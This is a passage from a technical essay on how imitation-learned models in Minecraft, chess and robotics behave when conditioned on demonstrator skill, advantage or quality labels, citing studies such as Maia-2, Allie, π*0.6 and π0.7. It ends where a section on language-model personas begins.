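The strongest Minecraft results come from a different method. In *HiSTEVE 1.0*, Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) taught a general vision-language model facts about Minecraft, trained it to imitate recorded play, and then used reinforcement learning on the outcomes of its own attempts. They added this last step because imitation alone left the model less reliable in menus, where small cursor errors matter more. A separate planner chooses the model's subtasks. The agent succeeded on 85.0% of one benchmark of short tasks, 20 percentage points above the best rival they tested, and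 on 37.4% of a harder benchmark. It can also make an iron pickaxe from scratch.

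## Chess models: demonstrators of known strength

STEVE-1's recordings do not show how good each player was, but online chess records do. The chess site Lichess publishes its games together with both players' ratings, which run from roughly 500 for a beginner to 3000 for the strongest humans. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

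with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives 76%. Engines such as Stockfish, which play far better than any human, can also judge individual moves, so researchers can see where a model goes wrong as well as whether it loses. Chess has no dice either, so good results are better evidence of skill than they are in the gambling task.

### A skill estimate inside the network

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small GPT-type networks on the moves of 16 million Lichess games, written as text without the players' ratings. The larger network, with 50 million parameters, scored 64% against Stockfish's weakest level, which Karvonen rates at about 1300.

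A network would predict a player's next move better if it could estimate the player's skill. To test whether the networks do this, Karvonen used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. Using activations from between turns 25 and 35, the probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights was 69.3% accurate, so training accounts for about 21 points of the accuracy. Skill is harder to recognise early in a game. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes a program that assigns players to one of seven skill groups and then uses that group's model. After 16 half-moves, it chose the right group at most 31.7% of the time.

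A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Karvonen therefore averaged the activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "skill vector". The table shows the networks' scores over 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest level, with this vector added to or subtracted from their activations.

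| Network and start of game | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Larger, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Smaller, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drops in the last column are weak evidence that the network estimates skill, because many ways of disturbing a network would make it play worse. The gains after random moves are harder to explain without such an estimate. Twenty random moves look like the work of a very weak player, and the probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. The network apparently continued as such a player would, and the added vector partly reversed this. The skill estimate corresponds to the factor p(k | h) in the formula for the demonstrator weight.

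In games with a normal start, the vector added only 2.7 points to the larger network's score. Karvonen suggests that the average player in the data, rated 1,690, already played better than the network could, which left little room for improvement.

### Better than every player in the data

*Transcendence* claims that a model can outperform its demonstrators by favouring the most probable action. It tested this with three 50-million-parameter chess networks, which learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively.

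The experiment varied the sampling temperature τ, which changes how a program draws a move from the network's probabilities:

p_τ(a) ∝ p(a)^(1/τ)

At temperature τ = 1, the program picks each move with the probability the network gives it. As τ approaches zero, it plays the most probable move more and more often. At τ = 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played near 1500. By the rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score 93% against one rated 1000. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

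These networks had no return or rating as input to steer them toward strong play. The game records included the result, but it came after the moves, so the networks could not use it to choose moves.

Favouring the most probable move can help when, for example, three players face the same three positions and each blunders in a different one.

| Position | Player A | Player B | Player C | Chance of the good move at τ = 1 | Most probable move |
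|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blunder | Good | Good | 67% | Good |
| 2 | Good | Blunder | Good | 67% | Good |
| 3 | Good | Good | Blunder | 67% | Good |

Each player finds two of the three good moves. A model that samples at temperature τ = 1 also finds two on average, but one that always plays the most probable move in effect takes a majority vote of the players and finds all three. The chance of a good move in each position rises to 80% at τ = 0.5 and to 99.9% at τ = 0.1.

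The vote outperforms the individual players only if they blunder in different positions. If A and B make the same blunder in position 1 and C blunders in position 2, the model always blunders in position 1. It then plays two good moves, the same number as each player.

*Transcendence* attributes the failure at 1500 to a lack of such diversity. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, while players rated 1500 may share gaps in their understanding. The paper found that players' moves in common positions varied less at higher caps. *Otter* (2026), a model that predicts human moves, correctly predicted 49.5% of moves by players rated below 1100 and 57.4% by those rated 1900 to 1999, which also suggests that stronger players are more alike.

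But the networks may have reached their own limit. Karvonen's network had the same number of parameters and learned from better players, yet it scored 64% against an opponent rated 1300, which implies a rating of only about 1400. The two papers rate Stockfish differently, so this comparison is rough. Training a larger network on players rated no higher than 1500 would help distinguish the explanations.

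The paper also proves that the same improvement can occur with a single expert who makes random mistakes, because the model can learn that expert's usual move and leave out the mistakes. In its measurements, the lowest temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move compared with τ = 1, with large gains in a few positions and small ones elsewhere. One would expect this pattern if the model were avoiding occasional blunders, whether one player or many make them.

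If the network estimates skill from the game history, as Karvonen's result suggests, a game without blunders should shift its predictions towards the moves of the strongest players below the cap. This could raise the model's play to the cap, but to exceed it, the model must also avoid those players' mistakes.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the vote more directly in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of a set of invented facts and were wrong about the rest. A small language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a sampling temperature of τ = 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

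They also describe a case where experts write more often about subjects they know well. An exact copy of the mixture can then beat every expert without a lower temperature, because the better expert supplies most of the data on each subject. For two experts a and b, this requires

E[ (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x)) ] > 0

where r is an expert's expected reward on question x and g is the probability that data on x came from that expert. Chess may have something similar, since players who often choose an opening supply many of the games that contain it and probably know it well. The position would then select among demonstrators without any request from the user.

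### Asking for a rating

Maia, an early series of chess models, used nine separate networks, each trained on players near one rating from 1100 to 1900. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input, grouped into 11 levels. The ratings adjust the network's attention, so they can change how it processes the same position. The table shows how often each model's top choice matched the human's move.

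| Human players' ratings | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 51.5% | 50.8% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 49.1% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| Above 2000 | 45.9% | 50.8% | 53.2% | 53.9% |

In each row, the best of the separate networks is one trained on players of a similar level, and Maia-2 does slightly better. With Maia-2, a rating label replaces the choice of network. Maia-2's preferred move usually stays the same when the rating changes. When Tang and colleagues varied the player's rating and kept the position fixed, the move changed at most 22% of the time. Varying the opponent's rating changed it at most 6% of the time.

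Maia-2 also models skill as increasing gradually. The probability it assigned to the correct move rose at every higher rating level in 27% of positions, compared with about 1% for the separate networks, which might predict a good move at one level and a blunder at the next.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, introduced Allie, a language-model-style network of 355 million parameters that reads the whole game. It represents a rating k as a blend of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000:

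e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

Allie's top choice matched 55.7% of human moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer model, Maia-3, matched 57.1% on the same test with fewer than a quarter of Allie's parameters. Maia-2 matched 52.0%. Allie and Maia-3 take earlier moves as input, which Maia-2 does not. *Otter* gained 7 to 8 points at every rating level from adding the game's history and clock times, so a rating leaves out much of what helps predict a player's next move.

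These scores do not show whether a model plays at its labeled level. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) objects that move-matching ignores the natural variability of human decisions. A model scores highest by choosing the most common move at each level, which is again the majority vote. A program that always plays this move could be much stronger than the people it predicts.

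### Does a high rating produce strong play?

To measure playing strength, Zhang and colleagues had several versions of Allie and the original Maia networks play 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The table shows each system's performance rating against opponents at the low and high ends of the rating range. Unless noted, the program set Allie's rating label to match the opponent's rating.

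| System | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, network nearest the opponent's rating | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, moves sampled at τ = 1 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, label always 2500, most probable move | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie with a fixed amount of search | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 |

A rating label of 1100 works well, but a label of 2500 produces play at only about 2136. When Allie sampled its moves, it was roughly even with opponents rated below 2100 but scored 11.1% against those above 2400. Always playing the most probable move recovers about a third of the shortfall, so random errors in sampling explain only part of it.

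Adaptive search makes up the rest. The program tries out possible continuations using Allie's own predictions of who will win, and searches longer in positions where Allie predicts that a human would think longer. Allie learned both predictions from human games, so the data contained enough information for strong play. The network probably couldn't do in a single pass what a strong player works out by looking ahead. Even when a label selects a strong demonstrator, the network can reproduce only as much of that demonstrator's play as it can compute. Karvonen's skill vector may have had little effect in games from the normal starting position for the same reason.

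Maia's strongest network learned from players rated around 1900, yet it performed at 2138. If it always played its most probable move, it may have gained strength by leaving out human errors, as in *Transcendence*.

The 2026 models do not settle whether a better network can follow high rating labels without search. Monroe and colleagues report that Maia-3's lead in move-matching grows with the players' rating, but not how strongly it plays at each label. *Matilda* (2026) puts its effective ceiling at 2600.

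Very low labels can also fail. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) added written instructions to a frozen chess engine network so that users could state the desired rating in words. Move probabilities changed fairly smoothly with the stated rating, but at ratings far below the training data's range, the model drifted back towards stronger play. They attribute this drift to the underlying engine network.

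### Asking for a particular player

Players with the same rating can have very different styles. An earlier method for imitating individuals needed 5,000 of a player's games to improve on Maia. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes Maia4All, which improved its predictions by about 1.9 percentage points with only 20 games. Maia4All learns a vector for each player in a pool of well-documented players. To model a new player, it explicitly selects the demonstrators that player resembles, then adjusts the resulting vector.

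*Amadeus* (2026) includes a version that changes even less, freezing the whole network and replacing the rating vector with 128 numbers fitted to one person's games. Since nothing else changes, any new style has to come from behaviour the network can already produce. This is closer to pure selection than STEVE-1, which trains the network further.

*Matilda* also fits vectors to individual players. Among club players, these vectors explained only 12% of the variation in rating. One reason may be that the underlying model receives the rating separately, so the vectors record mainly style. Skill and style are therefore at least partly separable in these models, and requesting a rating leaves much of a player's style unspecified.

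### What a low rating changes

A model asked to play like a novice might not represent a threat, or it might represent the threat and still choose a novice's move. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined this in Maia-2, using over a million positions where the model blunders when given a low rating label and plays the best move when given a high one. Probes trained to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy barely changed with the label.

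They then froze the network except for its final layer, which turns activations into moves, and retrained that layer to choose the best move. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still rose to 80.0% when the layer was retrained only on activations produced under the highest label. The activations therefore contained the information needed for a strong move even when the model played like a novice.

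Jiao and colleagues used positions that Maia-2 could already solve at its highest label, and trained a separate final layer for each of 71 concepts. Layers trained on one concept did poorly on others, so the result does not mean that the model has all of a strong player's skill available at a novice label. In a test without retraining, they amplified internal features linked to the relevant concept, which raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

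The rating label does affect some of what the network represents. Tang and colleagues found that probes recovered Stockfish's overall judgement of a position more accurately when Maia-2's label was higher, but recovered simple facts, such as whether a player has both bishops, equally well at every level. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) measured which attention heads in Maia-3 most affected each move as the label was raised from 700 to 2500. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average position of these heads shifted 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper in the eight-layer network.

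These models appear to share most of their chess knowledge across ratings and use it differently at each one. They don't seem to contain a separate novice and expert that the label switches between. The demonstrator weights describe which moves the model outputs, and a network can follow them without storing each demonstrator separately.

### Selecting a group and pooling within it

A rating label selects a group of demonstrators. Thousands of people are rated near 1500, and a model given that label learns the mixture of their moves, so the averaging argument applies within the group. Sampling at τ = 1 should give play near the group's level, as it did for Allie at 1100, while always choosing the most probable move should give stronger play. Allie's version with a fixed label of 2500 changed both the label and how it chose moves, so we can't attribute its 1799 against weak opponents to either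 change alone.

An experiment that shows selection must change the estimate or label of skill, keep the position the same, and find that the moves change to match. Maia-2 and Allie do this for most human levels, and Karvonen's skill vector does it for networks that never received a rating. The probes alone show only that a network represents the demonstrator's skill. *Transcendence* makes no such change, and its networks played above the best group they could have selected, so selection cannot explain the result. The remaining explanations are pooling across players and removing each player's lapses. Training on one player's games at a time would distinguish between them, though few people have played enough games to train a network from scratch.

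## Robot models told how well to perform

A chess rating sums up a player's results over many games, but robot researchers can label their recordings much more finely, down to whether a single second of work went well. The main examples come from Physical Intelligence, a company that trains vision-language-action models. These models start from a network pretrained on images and text, take in camera images and a written instruction, and output motor commands. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) labelled each recorded action as good or bad, then prompted the robot for good ones only. Prompts for π0.7, a successor from April 2026, include how fast and how well the robot should do the whole task.

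### Counting the steps still to go

π∗0.6 learns by a method called RECAP. A person marks each episode as a success or a failure, and the program derives all the rewards from that mark. Every step costs 1 point, a successful ending costs nothing more, and a failed one brings a large penalty. In a successful episode, the return-to-go is therefore minus the number of steps left.

A separate network, the value function, predicts this return from the camera images and the instruction. It assigns a probability to each of 201 possible return levels and takes the probability-weighted average. It learns from the returns that followed each situation in the recordings, so it estimates how well the demonstrators as a group do from a given situation.

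The advantage of an action compares two of these predictions, made N steps apart:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

Here oₜ is what the robot observes at step t, and V is the value function's prediction. When the model trains on a particular task, N is 50, which is one second on most of the company's robots. If the value function predicts 1,000 more steps, and one second later predicts 930, the advantage is −50 − 930 + 1,000 = 20, so the robot did 20 steps better than average. If a sleeve slips out of the gripper during that second and the later prediction is 990, the advantage is −40.

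The program then converts this number to a label. Actions above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive" in the model's input, and the others get "Advantage: negative". Each task has its own threshold. About 30% of the demonstrated actions pass it in pretraining, and about 40% of the robot's own attempts usually pass it later. A person can take over during an attempt to correct a mistake, and these corrections always count as positive. Training hides the label 30% of the time, so the network also learns to act without it. At run time, the label is always positive.

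Pretraining used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. For each target task, Amin and colleagues then trained the model on demonstrations of that task, let it attempt the task, added the attempts to the data, and retrained both networks. They could repeat this cycle several times. The demonstrators are therefore human operators and successive versions of the model. The policy generates its movements by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a short sequence of motor commands. It can keep two ways of grasping a shirt separate, whereas the robot version of Decision Transformer would average them.

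### How an advantage label deals with luck

If a robot makes coffee well for three minutes and then drops the cup, every earlier action gets a bad return. An advantage with a one-second window leaves out what happened after that second and uses the value function's estimate of the average outcome instead. A "positive" advantage label also means the same thing in every situation, which is that the action was better than usual from there. A user who asked for a return would have to guess what is achievable with each shirt, because a crumpled shirt takes longer to fold than a flat one.

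Luck within the window still affects the result, because the calculation uses what the robot saw one second later. The gambling task shows how much this can matter. Its three actions have average rewards of −5, −2.5 and 1, and the average across the data is −2.17. One could label each episode by its actual reward minus −2.17, or label each action by its average reward minus −2.17. The table shows what an agent does when asked for a label above zero.

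| Request | Chance of a₀ | Chance of a₁ | Chance of a₂ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | −2.17 |
| Return of 1 | 0% | 33% | 67% | −0.17 |
| Positive advantage, from actual rewards | 25% | 25% | 50% | −1.38 |
| Positive advantage, from average rewards | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

Only the label based on averages solves the problem, because the label based on actual rewards marks every winning gamble as a good decision. RECAP averages over what happens after the window but not within it, so it falls between the two. In pretraining, the window is the rest of the episode, so later luck also affects the label. Amin and colleagues accept this noisier estimate because it needs only one run of the value function per example, and they found it worked well on large and varied data.

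### Which demonstrators a positive label favours

Each label applies to a single action, so a skilled operator's fumble is labeled negative and a novice's good grasp is labeled positive. Still, asking the model for positive actions gives more weight to demonstrators who produce them more often. Suppose a skilled operator and a novice each supplied half the data, and in some situation 50% of the skilled operator's actions are positive and 30% of the novice's are. The weight on the skilled operator then rises from 50% to 62.5%. In that case, most of the effect comes from choosing among each operator's actions.

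The effect on the demonstrators' weights could be weaker still if the images show which operator is at work. For example, if the skilled operator always uses the same robot station, the value function can learn to predict fast work there. The label then reflects only how this operator's work compares with their own usual standard.

Corrections have the opposite effect. Suppose that in some situation half of the recorded actions are human corrections, all labeled positive, and 30% of the robot's own actions are positive. Requesting positive actions then raises the weight on the humans from 50% to 77%. Where people often step in, the label therefore partly selects a demonstrator by design. Amin and colleagues justify labeling every correction positive by assuming that experts always correct well, though they also say that even experts do not intervene with consistent quality.

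### Raising the threshold or exaggerating the label

Asking for a positive label, like asking for success, has a limited effect. If 40% of the recorded actions in a situation are positive, it can multiply an action's probability by at most 2.5. A stricter threshold for positive labels raises this limit. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations led to reliable but slow work, Amin and colleagues counted only about 10% of actions as positive, which raises the limit to 10.

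The other remedy is classifier-free guidance, as in STEVE-1. With I for the positive label and ℓ for the instruction, the guided policy is

π(a | o, ℓ) · [ π(a | I, o, ℓ) / π(a | o, ℓ) ]^β

rescaled to sum to 1. This is STEVE-1's rule with β in place of 1 + λ, and at β = 1 it is simply the policy with a positive label.

Guidance works only because the labels are noisy. The term in square brackets is proportional to the chance that action a gets a positive label. If the situation and the action always determined the label, that chance would be 0 or 1, and raising it to a power would change nothing. In practice, the same movement gets a positive label only some of the time. If one grasp gets it 60% of the time and another 30%, requesting a positive label favours the better grasp by 2 to 1 at β = 1 and by 5.7 to 1 at β = 2.5.

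High values of β pushed the robot's movements to the edge of what it had learned and made them too aggressive. Amin and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the threshold, evaluated the model at β = 1 by default, and used 1.5 to 2.5 where that helped. STEVE-1 worked best at 6 to 8 on the same scale, but it acts in Minecraft, where aggressive movements can't damage real equipment.

### Laundry, boxes and espresso

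The test tasks were folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a wider range of clothes, assembling and labelling cardboard boxes, and making a double espresso on a commercial machine. Amin and colleagues measured success rate and throughput, the number of successes per hour. On espresso and varied laundry, training on the robot's own attempts and the corrections as well as the demonstrations more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with training on demonstrations alone. Success rates reached at least 90% on every task except the varied laundry, where the team tested one of the hardest items, a button-up shirt. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

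Most of these runs mix corrections with the robot's own attempts, so they can't show which of the two mattered. The test of folding T-shirts and shorts is more informative because the team added only autonomous attempts, 300 in each of two rounds, and throughput still rose by 50%. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier model often got the collar wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time.

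In both tests, the new demonstrations came from the robot's own recent policy. The improvement therefore looks more like a reweighting of that policy's actions than the selection of a better demonstrator, although the original human demonstrations stayed in the data. This is consistent with the 2019 experiment by Kumar and colleagues, in which conditioning on advantage helped even with a single demonstrator.

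Amin and colleagues also compared two other ways to use the same value function on T-shirts and shorts. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, in small steps. Advantage-weighted regression imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage. Both methods used the data that trained the final π∗0.6, but they had far lower throughput than RECAP and struggled to improve on the model that had learned from demonstrations. Advantage-weighted regression produced a policy that succeeded fairly often but worked slowly.

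Weighted regression was at a disadvantage because it nearly ignores actions with a low weight, whereas a labelled model learns from all of them and still distinguishes good actions from bad ones. This resembles the Atari results. PPO was at a disadvantage because it needs the probability of each action, which flow matching does not provide exactly, and because it normally collects fresh data every few updates, which is impractical with real robots. The comparison therefore suggests that advantage labels suit this kind of model and data, but not that they are better in general.

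### Tests by other groups

Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, changed the label while keeping the trained network fixed, which none of the experiments above did. They used a related method for two-armed robots, training an earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, with a number from 0 to 1 in place of the good-or-bad label. They labelled successful episodes and corrective actions 1 and the actions that led to a mistake 0, and lowered the label towards 0 over the course of a failed episode. The robot folded a towel in 22 of 30 attempts when given a label of 1, and in 14 of 30 when given 0.

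The label seems to matter, though with 30 attempts each, the gap of 27 percentage points is only a little over twice its standard error. Even when given the label for the worst behaviour in its data, the robot still succeeded almost half the time. Perhaps the movements just before a mistake are mostly normal folding, or the network relies more on visual input than on the label.

Labels made a larger difference in training. On the same towel task, a policy trained on mixed successes, failures and recoveries succeeded 70% of the time with value labels and 20% without them, whether or not somebody disturbed the robot's work. Imitating only the successful demonstrations gave 40% undisturbed and 20% disturbed. Adding the failures and recoveries therefore helped only with labels, and without them it lowered the undisturbed rate.

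Liufu and colleagues also reproduced the part of RECAP that learns from recorded data. On towel folding and pouring water, it raised average success from 35% to 75% in normal conditions and from 20% to 60% under disturbance. With the same amount of recovery data, their own method scored 70% in normal conditions and 65% under disturbance. Each task appears to have had ten attempts, so neither method is clearly better, but the gains over the starting model are large enough to support advantage conditioning.

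A larger study, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), is less favourable. It used RECAP as a baseline on five tasks and tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had not supplied training data. The study's method imitates only the robots' successful episodes. When a robot fails, the method searches the successes for moments that resemble the lead-up to the failure and trains on those more often.

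| Task | Starting policy | RECAP | Failure-guided imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 85.8% | 91.7% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 82.5% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 79.2% | 75.0% | 98.3% |

RECAP improved on its starting policy in three tasks and fell below it in two. Only the phone-charging gain is much larger than chance could explain. The version tested here was also weaker than the original. It went through one round of improvement, and its pretrained model had not been trained on advantage labels, so it had to learn their meaning from a few hundred to about 1,400 episodes per task. The rival method had far more experience, training for seven to eight hours on 16 to 96 robots.

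The result still complicates the claim that a model needs labelled failures to do well. Failures can help identify which successes to train on, so the policy never has to imitate a bad action. But imitating successes alone was not enough. On phone packaging with 16 robots, the method reached 86.7% with the failure-guided search. Without it, the method reached 64.2%, which is below the starting policy.

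### Speed, quality and mistakes in the prompt

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, replaced the single label with a fuller description of how somebody did the task. Each training prompt can include three facts about the recording:

- *Speed* is the length of the episode in steps, rounded to the nearest 500.
- *Quality* is a score from 1 to 5 for the whole episode, given by a person.
- *Mistake* states whether the robot made an error in the present segment, such as missing a grasp.

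The prompt also includes the task and the current subtask, and may include pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Training leaves out all three facts 15% of the time and each one separately 5% of the time. The model can therefore work with any subset of them, and guidance can strengthen their effect. On the scale used above, Ai and colleagues set β between 2.3 and 3.2.

At run time, the model is always asked for quality 5 and no mistakes. The requested episode length is the 15th percentile of the recorded lengths for the task, which is shorter than 85% of the episodes. This pace is demanding but within what demonstrators have done.

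These labels let Ai and colleagues train on recordings that robot researchers usually throw away, including failed episodes, clumsy demonstrations and test runs of earlier models. They also included the episodes that π∗0.6 recorded during its own training, so the specialists for espresso, boxes and laundry are among π0.7's demonstrators. The prompt doesn't name these specialists, but they work fast and well, so asking for speed and quality should make π0.7 more likely to imitate them. For example, a specialist might supply 20% of the recordings for a task and humans the rest. If 60% of the specialist's episodes and 10% of the human ones were fast and flawless, the request would raise the specialist's weight from 20% to 60%.

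The results fit this account. A single π0.7 model, with no further training for any one task, performed about as well as the separate π∗0.6 specialists on all their tasks. Ai and colleagues also trained one version without recordings of robots' autonomous test runs, and another with these recordings but without speed, quality or mistake labels. Both did worse on every one of those tasks, with the largest gaps in throughput. The model needed both good demonstrators in its data and a way to tell them from the others.

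On varied laundry and box building, π0.7 had higher throughput than the specialists. This doesn't rule out selection, since requesting the 15th percentile can pick out the specialists' faster episodes. Ai and colleagues also suggest that poor recordings make the model more robust by showing it more situations. They compared success and speed, which don't establish whether π0.7 moves like a specialist. They know which model produced each recording, so they could compare π0.7's movements with those of the specialists and the human operators.

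### Adding worse data

A more controlled experiment used only human recordings of folding T-shirts and shorts. Ai and colleagues ranked the recordings by quality and speed and made four datasets from the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%. They trained two models from scratch on each dataset, one with the labels and one without.

The model trained with quality labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the data fell. Without labels, more data could make the model worse, because it copies the whole mixture, including the worse folding. The labelled model can learn from that folding how cloth behaves and how to recover from a bad position, while the request for quality 5 keeps it from folding that way.

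If the labels only picked out the best recordings, the labelled model should have done equally well when trained on the best 30% alone. The improvement from the remaining 70% must come from something that good and bad folding have in common. Multi-Game Decision Transformer showed the same pattern on Atari. Selection can still describe how the request works at run time, but the selected skill depends partly on what the model learned from weaker demonstrators.

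A request for a given quality and speed also cannot select between two operators who fold equally well and fast but in different ways. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) used labels for manner instead. They grouped demonstration videos by similarity, gave each group its own token, and trained a robot policy to follow the tokens. In one group of clothes-folding episodes, the operator first straightened a misaligned garment. In another, the operator finished by smoothing the cloth.

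A second network then learns from rewards which token to use, given the first camera image. This selects a way of working very directly, though not necessarily a particular person. Whether a garment needs straightening also depends on how it was lying, so some tokens may describe the situation as much as the demonstrator. On a simulated benchmark, the method succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the same reinforcement learning method without tokens. The tokens helped mainly by making the robot try more varied behaviour during training.

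### A shirt on an unfamiliar robot

The best evidence that π0.7 does more than select among demonstrators comes from a robot with two large industrial arms (UR5e). The data contained no laundry folding on this robot. The company had recorded most of its folding on a smaller, lighter two-armed robot, whose operators often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e robot, π0.7 grasped the cloth vertically, which suits the larger arms better.

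Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had an average of 375 hours of practice across its robots but had never folded a shirt on the UR5e. Each operator made three attempts without a warm-up. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the task on average, compared with 80% and 85.6% for π0.7. No whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, so one of the reported figures must be slightly off. With so few attempts, either success rate could easily be off by seven points. The model also used a second network that generated pictures of what the robot should achieve next, which improved the results significantly.

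No demonstrator had folded a shirt this way on this robot, so copying one of them cannot explain the result. But people had used the two-armed UR5e for other tasks, such as packing a bag into a backpack, and may have used vertical grasps there. If so, π0.7 combined folding learned from one set of recordings with grasps learned from another. This would be stitching across robots and tasks, with only the combination being new.

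π0.7 could also press the plunger of a French press, spin a desk fan and wipe a pair of headphones, although nobody had collected robot data for these tasks. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, but it could load one into the machine when a person talked it through the steps. Removing the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks made the model much worse at new short tasks, while removing a random fifth hurt its performance far less. The model's ability to combine skills therefore seems to depend on the variety of skills in its training data.

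Ai and colleagues warn that nobody can be certain which tasks are new to the model, because the dataset is so large that a related skill may appear in it under another name or as an incidental part of another job. They accept that the model may be "remixing" what it has seen, and argue that generalisation consists of such recombination. Success rates were between 60% and 80% on tasks, or combinations of task and robot, that they consider new, and often exceeded 90% on familiar tasks.

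These tests also don't show what the quality label contributes to new behaviour. The model always received a request for quality 5 and no mistakes, and the comparison without labels covered only familiar tasks. The label might help the model apply what it learned about good performance on other tasks to an unfamiliar one, or the instruction and the pictures alone might account for the new behaviour.

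### When the scene predicts the action

A condition can also have little effect, even when every training example includes it. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a vision-language-action model on simulated tabletop tasks without instructions. It succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model given instructions. The objects in front of the robot were usually enough to identify the task, because people tend to record one task many times in the same scene.

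Results on another set of simulated tasks, LIBERO, show when this works.

| Part of LIBERO | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the Goal part, different tasks can start from the same scene, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. Without an instruction, the robot can only guess which task to do. The model with instructions does very well there, so it has learned to use them when the scene doesn't determine the task. In the other parts, a high score is little evidence that a model follows instructions.

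Lian and colleagues explain this with a limit from information theory. With v for the scene, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action,

I(ℓ ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other once the scene is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction still is once the scene is known. If a cabinet in view always means "open the cabinet", the right side is zero, and the model has nothing to learn from the instruction. This becomes a problem when the scene changes. A model trained without instructions on varied recordings of real robots fitted those recordings reasonably well, but it almost never succeeded in a simulator that looked different.

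One training method requires the model's internal plan for an action to help predict the instruction better than the scene alone does. The success rate in simulation was 66.5%, compared with 55.2% for the same kind of model under ordinary training.

The same limit applies to a quality label. If every recording of a task has a score of 5, or if all the poor ones come from one recognisable room, the label adds nothing to what the camera shows. Guidance can't fix this, because there is no difference to amplify. The label becomes informative when the data includes good and bad work in the same surroundings, and π0.7 has many such recordings.

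Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 would follow instructions that went against the patterns in its training data. In the recordings of clearing a table, rubbish always goes into the bin and dishes into a tub, so they asked the robot to do the reverse. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, when the data showed only the opposite direction. The company's earlier models struggled with both requests. π0.7 did much better, but on the microwave task it depended on generated pictures of the next goal. A picture of the food back in the fridge influenced the policy more strongly than the words did, because it had been trained mostly to continue what people do in a given kitchen.

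## How far the parallel with language-model personas holds

Robot researchers usually know which operator or model produced a recording. A language model learns from text by a vast number of writers, and little of that text is labelled with the writer's character or skill. Marks and colleagues propose that the model nevertheless learns to simulate the people, fictional characters and machines that appear in its training text, which they call personas. Developers then post-train the model by rewarding or correcting its answers to users. According to the persona selection model, this refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

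### The evidence for personas

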